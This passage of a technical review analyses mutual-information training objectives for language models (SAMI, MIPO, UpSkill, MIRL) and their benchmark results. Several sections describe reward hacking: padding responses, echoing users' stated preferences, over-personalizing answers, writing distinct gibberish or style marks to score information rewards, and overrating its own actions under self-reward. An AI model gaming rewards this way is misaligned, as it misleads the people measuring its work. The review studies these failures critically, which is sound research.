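The evaluation may have used all four dialogue constitutions. The ceiling would then be 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, and the true MI could not exceed it either, since that is the entropy of four equally likely constitutions. Both values would be below this ceiling if they were in bits, but the published loss code uses natural logarithms, and 1.91 nats is above it.

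Alternatively, the average in the denominator may have left out the constitution that produced the response. As in the earlier example with 15 other prompts, this removes the ceiling, but the result is no longer a lower bound. The values for summaries with principles from the weaker writer started at 0.10 and 0.19, below all of these ceilings.

The rising curves still show that training strengthened the contrast, but the dialogue values don't measure how many bits a response reveals about its constitution.

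### Why SAMI needs a link to start from

SAMI trains on the assumption that the response written under "be detailed" is the more detailed one, without labels to confirm it. If the model tends to write less detailed responses under that instruction, training should strengthen that tendency, as in the earlier example of speakers that start out slightly disobedient.

If the model ignores the constitution completely, it learns nothing. Fränken and colleagues always take the most likely next token, so such a model writes the same text y under both constitutions. The row loss is then log 2 whatever the parameters are, because the two entries in each row are equal. In the columns, let q be the probability that y came from the first constitution. One column rewards a high q and the other a low q, so their average loss is

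−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = ½. The model is already there, so the update is zero.

A small difference is enough to get started, as the summaries show. But a model may not have even that for a harder principle.

The method also does not distinguish good principles from bad ones. It rewards the model just as much for being vague or ignoring ethics on request as for being helpful. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that it could train models to follow harmful principles, and they kept the dialogue responses out of their public repository. A higher score on "harmless" queries therefore means that the model is better at following an instruction to be harmless, not that it is harmless regardless of the instruction.

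### Gibberish and length

A model trained for too long can produce gibberish or lose what it learned earlier. Fränken and colleagues limited both risks by making only six updates. A KL penalty did not help in their first tests and made the algorithm more complicated. Limiting updates is a crude safeguard because nobody knows in advance how many are safe for another model or set of principles.

Dialogue responses also became longer during training. Fränken and colleagues trace this to normalizing across responses and compare it to a similar bias in DPO. The example matrix shows how this can happen. Under "be detailed", the short response is far more probable than the long one only because it is short, and this one mistake accounts for nearly all of the loss. The model can reduce the loss by making long responses more probable and short ones less so. Summaries did not grow this way, which they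 attribute to the principle calling for concise summaries.

*ENIGMA* (2025) instead adds the row and column losses to reinforcement learning that has a separate reward, so the losses don't have to define good behavior by themselves.

### A follow-up with more tasks

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2025) applied SAMI to coding, mathematics, role-play and other tasks. At first, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own training responses, but they did not differ enough between constitutions for it to learn from them. Govande therefore used responses from the instruction-trained version of the model. This fits the argument about the starting link, but it also means the model was no longer improving by itself.

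Govande then compared three versions of the model. One had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. The other two were trained further, one with SAMI and the other with DPO. GPT-4 judged all three twice, once when shown the principles and once without them.

| Comparison | Judge sees the principles | Judge does not see them |
|---|---|---|
| SAMI against supervised fine-tuning | 58% | 49–51% |
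| DPO against supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 49–51% |
| SAMI against DPO | 58% | 49–51% |

Govande expected the second result because the method strengthens the effect of an instruction in either direction. Writing LaTeX or plain text on request doesn't make a model a better writer in general. Still, the comparison shows that the result depends heavily on what the judge is asked. Judges can't tell whether the model became more obedient unless they see the principles, but if they do see them, they can't tell whether it became more useful.

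Math problems have right answers, so accuracy can be measured without a judge. Govande trained Mistral 7B with two pairs of principles, which contrasted "think step by step" with "answer concisely" and LaTeX with plain text. The table shows the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Attempts per problem | SAMI | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
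| 10 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 5% |

Govande suggests that some of SAMI's training was wasted because it treated the choice of LaTeX as equally important as reasoning in steps. Supervised fine-tuning also had the advantage of training only on the positive examples. SAMI's objective did not favor step-by-step answers over concise ones, as long as each matched its own instruction.

### MIPO and why it rewards PMI

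Nam and colleagues call their method mutual information preference optimization (MIPO). It applies the existing DPO loss to the pairs described earlier, in which the preferred response answers the right prompt and the rejected response answers another prompt. The rejected response can also come from the same prompt with the user's background removed or replaced with someone else's.

We can derive what DPO learns from such pairs. Let p be the reference model, which wrote both responses. For a prompt x, the chosen response comes from p(y|x). The rejected one comes from p(y), the distribution of responses over random prompts. Now suppose that someone sees two texts u and v and has to guess which is the chosen one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is u is

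p(u|x) p(v) / [p(u|x) p(v) + p(v|x) p(u)].

Dividing the top and bottom by p(u|x) p(v) turns this into

σ( PMI(x,u) − PMI(x,v) ),

with PMI(x,y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y) as before. DPO makes its own prediction for the same guess,

σ( β log(π(u|x)/p(u|x)) − β log(π(v|x)/p(v|x)) ),

and its loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answer. That average is lowest when the predictions equal the true probabilities. At the optimum, then, β log(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) equals PMI(x,y) plus a term that depends only on x, and so

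π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) exp(PMI(x,y)/β).

This is the formula for the best speaker under a KL penalty, with PMI as the reward. The PMI is computed under the reference model because that model generated all the responses. If the contrast is only in the user's background c, the same steps give the conditional PMI, log p(y|x,c) − log p(y|x).

Nam and colleagues set β = 0.1, which is strong pressure. In the earlier example with a good answer, a generic one and an echo, the best speaker at this setting would echo the question more than 99.9% of the time. Their models did not do this. One probable reason is that training changed the models little, because the learning rate was very low and there was usually only one pass through the data. Another is that the pairs contain only responses by the reference model, which seldom echoes. MIPO never samples from the model during training, whereas reinforcement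 learning would sample new responses as the model changed and reinforce any echoes among them.

### Personalized responses

Nam and colleagues tested personalization on three datasets. Two contain real people's choices between chatbot responses, from which GPT-4o inferred the users' preferences. The third, Multifaceted Bench, has artificial preferences. All models received the user's preferences in the prompt, and a larger model from the same family then scored how well each response suited the user. The win rates below are averages over the three datasets. They are measured against the responses that people had chosen or, for Multifaceted Bench, against responses by GPT-4o.

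| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6% | 77.5% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3% | 45.1% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.0% | 71.4% |

The contrast clearly matters, because supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses had little effect on any model except the 3B Llama, while both contrastive methods raised the scores of all five models. SAMI and MIPO were nearly tied on four of the five. The comparison slightly favors MIPO, because its column shows the best result from several types of rejected response for each dataset.

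The gains are smaller for larger models. Among the Qwen models, MIPO added 24 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9 at 3 billion and 2 at 7 billion. Larger models may already use most of the information they have about the user, which would leave little for training to improve.

Nam and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B on Multifaceted Bench and had four newer models judge it against the untrained version. The trained model won 54% to 62% of the comparisons, depending on the judge and the type of rejected response. With only 84 test prompts, chance alone could shift each figure by about 11 points either way. All four judges favored the trained model, but they judged the same responses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate tests would be.

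The drop in self-BLEU, which indicates more varied responses, also depends on the dataset. Most of it came from Multifaceted Bench, where the 3B Llama's score fell from 0.551 to 0.495. On the two datasets with real people, the same model's responses became slightly less varied.

### Which rejected responses work best

The choice of rejected response made a large difference. This table again shows average win rates over the three datasets. "Reshuffled" means a response the model wrote for a different question from a different user.

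| Model | No training | Reshuffled | Someone else's preferences | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6% | 83.6% | 84.7% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4% | 86.2% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3% | 54.5% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9% | 66.1% | 70.4% | 71.4% |

Reshuffled responses are easy to tell apart from the chosen ones, usually by topic alone, so the model learns little about the user from them. When both responses answer the same question, only the user's preferences distinguish them. The results closely match the earlier analysis of easy and hard alternatives.

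Nam and colleagues tried an even easier contrast on Multifaceted Bench, using random strings of letters and digits as the rejected responses. Only the 3B Llama improved noticeably, from 83% to 91%. The 1B Llama stayed at 80%, the 3B Qwen rose by one point, and the 1.5B Qwen fell from 39% to 35%. Any English sentence is better than a random string, so the model can distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one without using the prompt.

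With ten rejected responses per chosen response instead of one, the win rate rose for three of four models. For the 3B Qwen, it went from 71% to 79%.

For the two smallest models, leaving out the preferences worked better than swapping them, and it is less obvious why. One explanation is that a response without preferences is reliably generic, whereas someone else's preferences may happen to call for a similar response. A less welcome possibility is that leaving out the preferences also rewards responses for merely sounding personal. Suppose the phrase "Given your preferences" has a probability of 0.1 whenever the prompt contains preferences and 0.001 when it doesn't. If the rejected responses come from prompts without preferences, the phrase gets a reward of log 100, or 4.6 nats, although it suits every user equally well. If they come from prompts with someone else's preferences, it gets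 no reward, because its probability is 0.1 in both cases.

### Mathematics and multiple-choice questions

Nam and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics and science questions, using responses to other questions as the rejected responses. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of word problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column is for reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, whereas MIPO uses no answer key.

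| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | MIPO | Rewarding correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7% | 35.5% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 71.3% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.6% | 66.9% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.7% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

These results don't depend on a language-model judge, so they are harder to dismiss than the win rates. MIPO raised the average for every model, though by only half a point for the largest. The last column is a weak baseline, because rewarding correct answers lowered the average for three of the five models. Reinforcement learning with the right answers should normally do better than that, so its settings were probably poor.

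The reason for these gains isn't obvious, because the objective doesn't reward correct answers over wrong ones. A wrong solution to a problem about 32 chocolates can identify the problem as well as a right one does. The contrast could still help in at least two ways. First, small models often produce solutions that don't fit the question, and the objective gives these a lower score because a solution with the wrong numbers reveals less about the problem. Second, the optimum raises the reference model's p(y|x) to a higher power, which concentrates probability on answers that were already likely for that question. This helps when the most likely answer is usually right. Consistent with this, Nam and colleagues found that the trained models were more confident when they answered multiple-choice questions correctly. Neither mechanism would give a model new knowledge, and both should help less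 as models improve.

### What the judges could detect

The personalization results depend on the judges' scores. Under the main judging prompt, judges give a response 1 point if it is general and 5 if it sufficiently addresses the user's preference. The prompt includes no criterion for whether the response is correct or answers the question.

The scores suggest that this evaluation leaves a lot out. On Multifaceted Bench, the 1B Llama won or tied 80% of comparisons with GPT-4o before training and 93% after, though GPT-4o was given the same preferences. A 1-billion-parameter model is worse than GPT-4o at answering questions in general, so the judge must have either given many ties or scored mainly on signs of personalization.

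Nam and colleagues checked their judges against people's choices and report accuracies of about 92% to 94%, counting ties as correct. By this measure, a judge would be 100% accurate if it gave every response the same score, as one of the smaller models they tested nearly did.

| Judge | Dataset | Ties count as correct | Ties count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Community Alignment | 92% | 76% |
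| Llama 3 8B | PRISM | 92% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Community Alignment | 94% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | PRISM | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (not used for the results) | Community Alignment | 100% | 6% |

Even the stricter figures are probably too high. The judge reads a description of the user's preferences that GPT-4o inferred from which responses the user chose. If the user chose a short answer and GPT-4o therefore wrote that they like short answers, the judge can easily predict that choice.

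The sample responses show both real improvement and restating of the user's description. One user said they liked answers that are sensitive to dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health, then asked about the earlier example of a person who joins a colleague for lunch. The untrained 3B Llama misunderstood the question and discussed the coffee shop. The trained model answered it, but under the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters", which come straight from the user's description of themselves. It also suggested that the person might have a cultural preference for salads, though the dialogue gives no evidence of this. It listed the most plausible motive, spending time with the colleague, last.

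For another user, who enjoys hidden meanings, the untrained model wrote that the person didn't really want a salad and was trying to avoid the coffee shop. The trained model's answer still reflected the user's preference but was more sensible. It suggested that the person wanted a break from eating at their desk and perhaps felt obliged to be polite.

The judges in the 70B test answered more specific questions, such as whether a response used rich and vivid language. A response can't meet that standard just by mentioning that the user likes vivid language. These questions better test whether a model follows a preference, but they still don't test whether the preference was relevant.

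### Answers that should be the same for everyone

Over-personalization means using information about a person when it doesn't help them. The objective encourages this because an answer that suits everyone equally has a conditional PMI of zero.

Suppose a user has mentioned that she is a nurse and asks for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.9, whether or not it knows her job. It also has a probability of 0.01 of adding a remark about nursing, which falls to 0.0001 if the prompt leaves out her job. The plain answer has a PMI of zero, and the one about nursing has log 100. At the optimum with β = 1, their weights are

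0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.01 × 100 = 1,

so the remark about nursing is already slightly more likely than the plain answer. With β = 0.1, the plain answer would all but disappear. The judging prompt has the same bias, since "Paris" is a general response and would deserve 1 point out of 5.

Even a relevant stated preference predicts a person's choices poorly. Nam and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best reward models, given people's stated preferences or past conversations, predicted their choices only 60% to 62% of the time. Fitting a response more closely to a stated preference may therefore do little to help the person who stated it.

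A better evaluation would include many questions to which the user's background is irrelevant, and count how often a model mentions it anyway. It could also delete every explicit mention of the user's preferences from a response before judging it. A reader should still be able to tell from the vocabulary and examples if the model has adapted its explanation for a seventh grader, but not if it has only put "since you're in seventh grade" above a textbook paragraph. Govande's pair of judges would help too, since a model that makes its answers worse by following preferences should win when the judge sees the preferences and lose when it doesn't.

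## Reinforcement learning on a language model's own information estimates

MIPO scores responses with a frozen model, using text that the model wrote before training. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses as it changes, and researchers can also take the probabilities in the score from the changing model. For a prompt x and a user's background c, a response y then earns

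log π(y|x,c) − log π(y|x),

where π is the model in training. The model can raise this reward by writing something that suits the user better, or by the trick described earlier of making its usual response less likely when the background is missing.

How hard training pushes toward this trick depends on the algorithm. With r for the reward, the exact gradient of the average reward is the average of

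r × ∇ log π(y|x,c) − ∇ log π(y|x).

The first part makes well-rewarded responses more probable. The second part is the trick, since it lowers the probability of the model's own responses when the background is missing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, normally treats each reward as a fixed number, so it leaves out the second part. The trick should then occur only as a side effect of other parameter changes.

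The reward for a given text can still grow under PPO. In the earlier example, "Given your preferences" had a probability of 0.1 when the prompt contained preferences and 0.001 when it didn't, which gave a reward of 4.6 nats. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the reward rises to log 900, or 6.8 nats, just because the model now uses the phrase more. With a frozen model, the reward would still be 4.6 nats.

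The reward also has no ceiling. If π(y|x) were an exact average over users, the average reward would be the conditional MI, which cannot exceed the entropy of the users' backgrounds. But the probability after a prompt with no background is not that average, so the average reward is

I(C;Y|X) + KL divergence of the average response distribution from the no-background distribution.

The second term is why the opening "Sure, here's an answer" raised the estimate in the earlier example even though it gave no information about the prompt. This term can grow without limit as such an opening becomes rarer after prompts with no background.

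### Online training compared with MIPO

Nam and colleagues used PPO to train five models on this reward, on a judge's score, and on a weighted sum of the two. The judge, a frozen copy of the model in training, rated each response from 1 to 5 on how well it suited the user. The table shows average win rates over the three personalization datasets.

| Model | No training | MI reward | Judge's score | Both | MIPO |
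|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6% | 78.6% | 73.6% | 77.7% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 82.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 37.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9% | 63.3% | 65.5% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 68.6% | 73.4% | 76.3% | 71.4% |

The rows for the two 3B models are less reliable. On Community Alignment, the paper reports the same result and standard deviation for both models with the MI reward, and does so again with the combined reward, which is probably a copying error.

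The MI reward alone hardly helped any model, and the smallest Qwen's win rate on Community Alignment fell from 63.5% to 39.7%. Nam and colleagues see the online results as support for their view that this reward encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. But win rates can't establish that, because a model that training damaged without reward hacking would also lose comparisons.

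Some details suggest more ordinary problems. The smallest Qwen fell slightly further when PPO used only the judge's score, which contains no MI. That judge was unreliable. It scored the response people chose above the one they rejected in only 28% of cases on Community Alignment and 43% on PRISM. The published PPO settings also start with a KL weight of just 0.001. SAMI also computes its loss from the model in training, yet it nearly matched MIPO on four of the five models. Using the model's own current probabilities therefore does not by itself ruin training, at least when the loss compares a fixed set of responses.

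The results for the 7B Qwen are the hardest to explain as hacking. Training on both rewards beat MIPO on all three datasets, with 86.0% against 81.5% on Community Alignment, 64.4% against 58.8% on PRISM and 78.6% against 73.8% on Multifaceted Bench. It also beat training on the judge's score alone on all three, so the MI term seems to have helped. However, these figures come from a single training run, and the lead over MIPO is 24 of 478 test prompts. The comparison also favors training on a judge, because the evaluation uses a larger judge with the same question.

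A direct test would score the final responses with both the trained model and the original. If only the trained model's score rose, that would mean the probabilities had changed more than the text. If both scores rose while win rates fell, the responses would have become easier to identify but less useful.

### Rewarding a response for revealing its code

*UpSkill* applies a similar reward to arbitrary codes like those in skill discovery. Each prompt starts with a code, such as "Strategy 3", followed by a math problem. The model earns one reward for a correct answer and another for text that reveals the code. At test time it makes one attempt with each of five codes, in the hope that the attempts will use different methods.

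For each token, the information reward adds

log π(token | problem, code, text so far) − log(average of the same probability over all codes).

Suppose there are two codes, and a response to code 1 has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 under code 1 and 0.1 under code 2. The average of the two probabilities is 0.5 for every token, so each token adds log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats. The exact PMI is lower because the first token already makes code 1 90% likely. With those weights, the second token's average probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it adds only log(0.9/0.82), or 0.09 nats.

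| Token | *UpSkill*'s score (nats) | Exact PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Second | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.76 | 0.69 |

With two equally likely codes, the exact total cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. *UpSkill*'s score has no such limit, and in one run with five codes it averaged 8.05, although log 5 is 1.61. The score keeps rewarding information that a reader already has. A mark that recurs throughout the response therefore scores higher than a single choice of method at the start, even if both identify the code perfectly. Writing in Spanish, for example, would add to the score with nearly every word.

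### Success over several attempts

The researchers trained three models on 2,000 problems from GSM8K and tested them on 500 others. The table compares the share of problems solved in a single attempt with the share solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Model and rewards | One attempt | Any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no training | 53.4% | 86.0% |
| Correct answers | 58.5% | 89.8% |
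| Information | 61.6% | 91.2% |
| Both | 64.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 77.0% | 90.4% |
| Correct answers | 84.2% | 93.2% |
| Information | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Both | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, no training | 31.2% | 70.4% |
| Correct answers | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| Information | 21.8% | 62.0% |
| Both | 20.4% | 60.6% |

Qwen clearly benefited, even without the reward for correct answers. When the information reward was added to the correctness reward, Llama solved only four more of the 500 problems within five attempts, and its single-attempt success fell by 6 points. The smallest model got worse on both measures. These results come from the best runs for each method, and the researchers did not evaluate runs that had clearly collapsed. On a programming test, the trained Llama did worse than the original.

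Trying different methods can help even if none of them is better on average. If a model solves a problem half the time, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 75% of the time. Now suppose one code leads to a method that works 90% of the time and another leads to one that works 10% of the time. The average is still 50%, but with one attempt for each code, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%.

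*UpSkill* includes a proof that more MI between codes and responses guarantees a larger gain of this kind. The proof assumes that the more a code changes the model's usual text, the more it changes the model's success rate. Codes that change only the style of the text break this assumption. If one code makes the model answer in English and the other in Spanish, and each answer is right half the time, the MI is at its maximum but the chance of at least one success is still 75%.

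A smaller experiment used a task in which answers could not vary in style. A tiny network received three digits and had to write an expression that combined two of them with an operator to give the third. With only a reward for correct answers, the success rate was 79.3% for both one attempt and five, because the network gave the same answer for every code. Adding the information reward raised five-attempt success to 89.7% but cut single-attempt success to 39.0%. The codes now stood for different operators, and with one code the network always tried division or remainders.

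But a KL penalty without the information reward did better on both measures. Starting from the same network, it gave a success rate of about 91% with one attempt and 93% to 94% with five. Adding the information reward to the penalty usually lowered both rates. Much of the original problem therefore seems to have come from training without a restraint, which the simpler KL penalty could provide.

### Different methods or different styles

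In the GSM8K experiment, the codes often produced different styles. The researchers observed that tokens tended to differ in formatting or paraphrase more than in strategy. In one Qwen model, some codes led to answers in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. In a Llama model, one code gave chaotic answers that referred to themselves, a second gave clean steps, a third began by repeating the problem, a fourth gave very long explanations, and a fifth resembled the second.

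The full sample responses show the same thing. The problem is to find the difference in weight between two people's laundry when a third person does 400 pounds. Both responses divide 400 by 4 and by 2, then subtract, though one writes the steps as equations with letters for the unknowns.

This is direct evidence that an information reward can lead a language model to use style to mark which input it received. In some runs, though, the model earned the reward by writing a different kind of gibberish for each code. In one Llama run, the information score averaged 6.35 over the last 100 steps, while only 1% of the answers were correct.

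As in skill discovery, though, the codes have no meaning that a response could get wrong. With a real instruction, a model might add a mark that identifies the instruction instead of following it, and *UpSkill* can't show how often that would happen. The SAMI and MIPO samples contain repeated principles and preferences, which are easy to spot, but neither method's evaluation tested for subtler marks. One could test for them by translating all responses into one language, putting them in one format and paraphrasing them, then checking whether a new listener can still tell which instruction the model had. If it can't, the information was probably in the style.

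*UpSkill* tried to reward differences in meaning directly, by using a separate network to turn each response into a vector and estimating the MI between these vectors and the codes. With five codes and six responses for each, the estimate used 30 points per problem and was very noisy. It often destabilized training, and some of Qwen's codes ended up producing incoherent or repetitive text. Using 10 or 20 codes didn't help either, perhaps because many school problems have only one or two sensible solutions.

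### A small information reward for describing images

*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the information reward a much smaller role. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that describes an image, then reasons about it and answers a question. Here c is the image. Each description token's score is its log-probability with the image minus its log-probability without it, both under the model in training.

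Three choices limit how much the model can gain from inflating this score. The score is an average over tokens, so length alone doesn't raise it. It is capped at 0.5 nats, the point where the image makes a typical token about 1.65 times as likely. It makes up only 10% of the description's reward, and the rest depends on whether the final answer is right.

The program also uses the score to choose which descriptions to continue. The model writes ten, and the program keeps the six with the highest scores and generates two solutions from each. In one description that scored 0.42, the model gave the angle in a triangle and noted which lines were perpendicular. In another that scored 0.08, it wrote only that the picture seemed to show a math problem about triangles.

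| Training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No information weight in the reward | 68.4% |
| Only information in the description's reward | 68.8% |
| 10% information, 90% correct answers | 70.2% |
| 10% information, with descriptions chosen at random | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training with 16 solutions per question | 69.8% |

When the description's reward depended only on information, the score rose fastest, but accuracy was lower than with the 10% weight. A description can depend strongly on the image and still misread it or leave out what the question needs. The differences are small, and the version with no information weight did best on the two general image benchmarks.

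*ENIGMA* applies its SAMI-style InfoNCE term to a 1-billion-parameter language model. The paper describes the term as moving the representations of matching responses and principles closer together. The separate reward depends only on whether the model puts its reasoning and answer in the right tags. An MI score breaks ties, and a penalty limits changes in the model's internal representations.

The researchers report gains of 6.9 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The GPQA gain is a relative increase of 51%, so the score must have risen from about 13.6% to 20.5%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so some of the gain may come from putting answers in a readable format. The InfoNCE term's contribution is also hard to separate because so many parts changed together.

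In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for mutual information between their written reasoning and their outputs. They report not seeing the reasoning turn into a copy of the output.

### Self-evaluation and a term with the opposite sign

In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act in simulated settings, such as a house where the player has to cook a meal. Most actions earn no points, so after each game the model reads the whole record and rates each of its actions +1 or −1. These ratings become extra rewards.

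Despite the method's name, the reward is the model's opinion and not an estimate of MI. MI appears only in the theoretical analysis, which compares the model with an imaginary player who knows how the game will continue. The KL divergence between their choices of action splits into

I(action;future | past) + KL divergence of the imaginary player's average choices from the model's.

Yao and colleagues want this sum to be small, so their MI term has the opposite sign from the one in empowerment. A small value means that knowing the future would hardly change which action to take, so a model without that knowledge can choose almost as well.

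However, the derivation doesn't show that training lowers the MI. The MI belongs to the imaginary player, so changing the model's choices doesn't change it for a given set of ratings. The proof that connects the rewards to a KL divergence also uses the opposite direction, from the model to the imaginary player. The two directions generally give different values. Between a 50–50 choice and a 90–10 choice, for example, the divergence is 0.51 nats one way and 0.37 the other.

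The experiments show what can happen when a model rewards itself. An 8-billion-parameter Llama overrated the action of checking what it was carrying, judging it useful 81% of the time. After the model was trained on these ratings, the action rose from 8.5% to 24.3% of all its actions. When Yao and colleagues added a reward for self-ratings that matched the points actually scored, the share fell to 14.3%. On new cooking games, the success rate was 17.2% before training, 24.5% after training on the game's points, 25.6% with the model's ratings added, and 28.9% with the reward for accurate self-ratings as well.
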